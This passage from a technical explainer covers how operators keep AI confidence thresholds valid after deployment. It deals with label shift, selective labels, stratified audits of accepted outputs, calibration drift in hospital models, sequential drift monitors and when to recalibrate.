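An agent may also need to stop partway because it lacks a fact that only a person can supply. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this by withholding information the agent needs. The agent can discover some of these gaps only after it starts work. Agents almost never succeeded when they couldn't ask questions, and when they could, they rarely asked at the right time. The benchmark scores both the share of the agent's questions that were necessary and the share of gaps it asked about, so an agent can't do well by asking constantly.

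Reinforcement learning on this score improved a model with 32 billion parameters, which suggests that developers can train the skill. In these tasks, though, an agent has to fill every gap to succeed. In ordinary work, it can sometimes make a reasonable assumption, and whether it should ask a person instead depends on how much harm a wrong assumption would do. The probability of success alone isn't enough to decide whether to ask. A task with a 60% chance of success may need one missing fact that a person can supply in a short answer, or it may be too hard for the agent, so that a person has to take over.

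## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

A calibration result applies to later cases only if they come from the same population as the cases the analyst checked. This holds for every kind of calibration, from a correct average to multicalibration.

Grouping loss turns into miscalibration when the mix of cases changes. In the example with groups A and B, a confidence of 0.96 matched the overall accuracy of the 1,000 outputs because group A, with 98% correct, made up nine-tenths of them. If new users raise group B's share to half, only 88% of the outputs with that confidence are correct, although the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. Accepting these outputs costs more than reviewing them once B's share passes 15%.

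A new task brings inputs that nobody has checked, and a new model version may assign confidence scores differently. Professional practice also changes. For example, Van Calster and colleagues mention that European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos and freeze more, which may disrupt models that predict a live birth. If reviewers become stricter, their reviews have a different effect, and the labels also change because reviewers decide what counts as an error. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using a model can itself change the mix of patients and how their characteristics relate to outcomes. When the model being overseen also produces the confidence score, the score is informative only if the model behaves in use as it did in validation.

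### When the error rate doubles

In the simplest case, errors become more common, but the distribution of scores within each group, correct outputs and wrong ones, stays the same. Statisticians call this label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic model used where the disease is more or less common than before.

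Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an error are multiplied by the same factor at every confidence level:

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

For an output with a confidence of 0.95, the odds of error have risen from 1:19 to 2.25:19, a probability of 10.6%, so accepting the output now costs 2.1 units on average. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the calibration intercept is −0.81 and the slope is still 1. Subtracting 0.81 from the logit of every score fully corrects the calibration. Alternatively, the operator can raise the threshold to 0.977. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general formula for several classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new rate to its old one and rescales the results to sum to 1.

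An operator can estimate the new error rate without labels if label shift is the only change. With score A, 55% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones have a confidence of 0.99. If the share of outputs at 0.99 falls from 50% to 45%, the error rate must have risen to 20%. Alexandari and colleagues recommend a maximum-likelihood method that applies this idea to all the scores at once. The method needs no retraining, but the probabilities have to be calibrated first.

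The same fall from 50% to 45% has another possible explanation:

| What changed | Error rate at 0.99 | Error rate at 0.81 | Overall error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors became more common (label shift) | 2.2% | 34.5% | 20% | 0.75 |
| More inputs are of the harder kind | 1% | 19% | 10.9% | 0.73 |

In the second row the score is still calibrated, and an intercept update would miscalibrate it. The scores alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes more generally that, unless something is known about the kind of shift, only labelled cases from the new population can show how well a system performs there.

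The direction of cause helps in judging whether label shift is a reasonable assumption. A disease causes its symptoms, so the symptoms plausibly look the same when the disease becomes more common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that label shift makes no sense for weather forecasts, because today's conditions produce tomorrow's weather. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, likewise argues that a changed mix of patients affects discrimination and calibration differently in diagnosis and in prognosis. Whether an output is correct depends on the input and the model, which is closer to the weather case, so label shift is probably an approximation at best for confidence scores.

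### What an intercept update can't repair

An intercept update moves every logit by the same amount, so it fails when calibration has changed more at some confidence levels than at others. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports on a thyroid cancer model whose AUROC stayed close to 0.90 at a new centre. The number of patients who had the event was only 61% of what the model predicted. An intercept update could correct that, but the calibration slope was 0.304, so the predictions would still have been far too extreme.

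An intercept update also fails when the change affects only one group. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.96, and 100 of them come from a new form template that raises their error rate from 4% to 40%. Then 76 of the 1,000 are wrong, and accepting them all costs 1,520 units. A pooled update lowers the confidence of all 1,000 to 0.924 and sends them all to review, which costs 1,000 units. Reviewing only the 100 outputs from the new template costs 820 units.

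### No labels where confidence is highest

Finding out which kind of change has happened requires outputs with known outcomes. A threshold policy provides these only for escalated outputs, because nobody checks the accepted ones, where errors do the harm. With score A, every reviewed output has a confidence of 0.81. Reviewers could confirm each month that 81% of these are correct while the error rate among outputs with a confidence of 0.99 rose from 1% to 10%. The loss on 5,000 accepted outputs would then rise from 1,000 units to 10,000.

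Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and describes an older medical version called verification bias, in which only some patients receive the definitive test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if those defendants are released. A review policy differs from bail in that labels are missing for accepted cases rather than rejected ones.

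In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied a medical system with the same gap. Their models predict blood test results and advise clinicians not to order a test when the result is nearly certain. If clinicians follow the advice, the only results left to check the model against are those it could not predict with near certainty. In simulations with three models and 10,000 test orders for each, the AUROC calculated from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital could therefore abandon a working model, and operators who judge a model by its accuracy on the cases sent for review risk the same mistake.

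The effect of missing labels on calibration depends on why they are missing. If only the confidence score decides which outputs get checked, accuracy can be estimated without bias at the checked confidence levels, but accuracy at the others is unknown. If an output's correctness affects whether it gets checked, the calibration curve is wrong even where there is plenty of data. Labels from customer complaints have this problem because people rarely report correct outputs. Complaints show that some errors got through, but a rise in complaints may mean only that customers are paying more attention.

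Statistical weighting alone can't make up for the missing labels above the threshold, because it weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked, and that chance is zero there. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also find that standard corrections often fail when labels are selectively missing, even if no hidden factor influenced the decisions. They suggest filling in missing labels where experts decide consistently, which helps only if experts have judged similar cases.

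Corbin and colleagues propose withholding the model's advice at random, with a known probability. Clinicians then still order some of the predictable tests, and if the probability is 5%, each result counts 20 times. In the simulations, the weighted AUROC matched the true AUROC on average for every setting, but it varied more when the probability was very small.

### Auditing accepted outputs

In a review policy, the equivalent is to send a random sample of accepted outputs to a reviewer. As with the earlier 1% target, 300 audited outputs without an error show that the error rate is probably below about 1%. The audit uses 300 units, compared with the 4,000 that score A saves. It also recovers some of those units by catching errors. At a 1% error rate, it finds three errors on average, which saves 60 units, and at 5%, the average saving equals the 300 units used.

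An operator can sample some categories more heavily than others, as long as the choice within each category is random. Suppose a system has accepted 5,000 outputs, and the operator audits 100 from each of three categories:

| Category | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group, well above the threshold | 4,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 40 |
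| Main group, just above the threshold | 600 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 36 |
| Small group | 400 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 48 |

The estimated error rate among accepted outputs is 2.5%, or 124 in 5,000, which is below the 5% limit. This estimate comes from multiplying each category's error rate in the audit by its number of accepted outputs, then adding the results. The raw audit rate is higher, at 19 in 300, or 6.3%, because the audit deliberately oversampled risky outputs.

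The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, roughly the same as for a simple random sample of 300, but a simple sample would contain only about 24 outputs from the small group and 36 from just above the threshold. With 100 outputs from the small group, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 20%. That is enough to justify sending the group to review, though a subtler failure would take many more labels to detect. The interval for outputs just above the threshold runs from about 2% to 13%, so it isn't clear whether to accept them.

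Auditing very few outputs from the large, safe category would be a mistake. Each error found there stands for 40 accepted outputs. If the operator had audited only 20 outputs from that category, one error would have stood for 200 and raised the overall estimate by 4 points.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of this kind, on labels for 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers checked 90 tasks without seeing the original labels and found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both were in a category of 149 tasks, of which the audit covered 25, so weighting by category size gives an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because categories without an observed error may still contain some. In one such category, they checked 40 tasks and found no errors, which is compatible with an error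 rate of up to about 7%.

They also re-examined every label the reviewer disagreed with, which matters when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong and auditors mistakenly reject 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate nearly doubles.

An audit large enough to put a limit on the error rate may still be too small to test calibration at each confidence level. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, offer a test that needs no bins and uses the same running total as the cutoff calibration error. The final total tests mean calibration, and the largest deviation along the way, after adjusting for the final total, tests moderate calibration. Their simulations suggest that the sum of p(1 − p) over all cases, where p is the confidence, should be at least 30. By that rule, the test needs about 630 outputs at a confidence of 0.95 or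 about 3,000 at 0.99.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation began using them. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time.

| System predicts | Slope: validation | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later | AUROC: validation | AUROC: first 6 months | AUROC: later |
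|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: confirmed diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The predictions of all four systems became too extreme. In systems A and B, the slope fell by 0.13 within six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. An operator who tracked AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late. If the slope of a confidence score fell to 0.71, and confidence and accuracy still agreed at 0.5, only 89% of outputs with a confidence of 0.95 would be correct. Updating the intercept would not fix that. System D, by contrast, had the smallest fall in slope but the largest in AUROC.

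Calibration worsened most when more inputs were missing or arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had no clear association with calibration. These are correlations from four systems in one organisation, so they don't establish the cause. They are still useful because missing inputs are visible immediately, while outcomes took one to three days for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. The operator of a document system could track how many fields arrive blank.

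*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* also found that models lost calibration over time but kept their discrimination. It tested seven kinds of model that predicted kidney injury and death within 30 days for patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

### Monitoring over time

An operator who tests a stable system every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor whose chance of raising any false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs. For each case, the monitor calculates where the outcome fell within the predicted distribution and ranks that value among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor works like a gambler who bets at fair odds that some ranks will come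 up more often than others, and who always stakes all the winnings. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%, so the alarm goes off at that point.

In 10,000 simulated data streams, the false alarm rate was 3.8%, and the monitor detected the change in all the other streams. On average, it needed 77 labelled cases to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input range and spread. An operator who audits 6% of accepted outputs would collect 77 labels after about 1,300 accepted outputs and 1,919 labels after about 32,000. An older detector called ADWIN needed 27, 27 and 115 cases for the same three types of change, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. ADWIN was clearly better on this test, which had only 2,500 stable cases per stream, but it has no guarantee for longer periods.

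Farran's monitor also responds only to change. It never flags a score that is overconfident from the start and stays that way, but it can flag an improvement in calibration.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a chart for detecting a particular fault, which the user specifies as a shift and scaling of the logit, equivalent to an intercept and slope. The chart adds up evidence for that fault from each prediction and its outcome. To watch for the doubled error rate above, an operator would specify an intercept of −0.81 and a slope of 1. With a likelihood-ratio score, each wrong output at a confidence of 0.95 then adds ln(0.106/0.05) = 0.75 to the total, and each correct one subtracts 0.06. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't offset evidence of a later deterioration.

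The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), a monitor similar to Farran's raised an alarm within 500 steps in three of 20 runs with moderate drift and nine of 20 with high drift.

### Whether to recalibrate at once

Some systems respond to drift almost automatically. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one that updates its calibration curve as outcomes arrive and, when the error passes a limit, selects recent stable data for recalibration. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to refitting a model before asking why it is miscalibrated. As an example of what they oppose, they quote Van Calster and colleagues' advice to consider updating a model whenever validation shows poor calibration.

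The main example is a model from hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. For most other hospitals, the original model is better than a version recalibrated for hospital B if hospital B's methods are unusual, but worse if hospital A's are. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's methods, the original is better even at hospital B.

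In one real case, a model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer, possibly because doctors had begun to take 12 tissue samples instead of six and pathologists were grading more tumours as high-grade. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after researchers refitted the intercept. The models had been developed using data from younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol relate to dementia differently.

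Knowing such causes helps hospitals that have no data of their own. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately at each would be impractical.

The argument is convincing for a correction that other sites will use or that may outlast its cause. If a scanner update leaves fields blank, the operator should repair the scanner, because a recalibrated score would be underconfident once the fields are filled again. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave a threshold unchanged during the investigation, because errors get through in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has examined the causes, and they consider even a partial understanding useful.

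Temporarily raising the threshold avoids most of this conflict. In the example of the doubled error rate, accepting an output with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected loss 1.1 units higher than reviewing it. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.977 and the error rate turns out to be back at 10%, each unnecessary review adds at most about 0.5 units of expected loss. The operator can reverse the change at any time, and the original scores stay available for finding the cause.

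If the cause turns out to be permanent, the size of the new sample limits how much of the model can be refitted. Van Calster and colleagues suggest adjusting the intercept first and refitting the whole model only with a relatively large sample. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that full refitting discards the old data and can overfit the new. After any repair, earlier audits no longer describe the system in use, so showing again that its error rate is below 1% requires checking another 300 accepted outputs and finding no mistakes.
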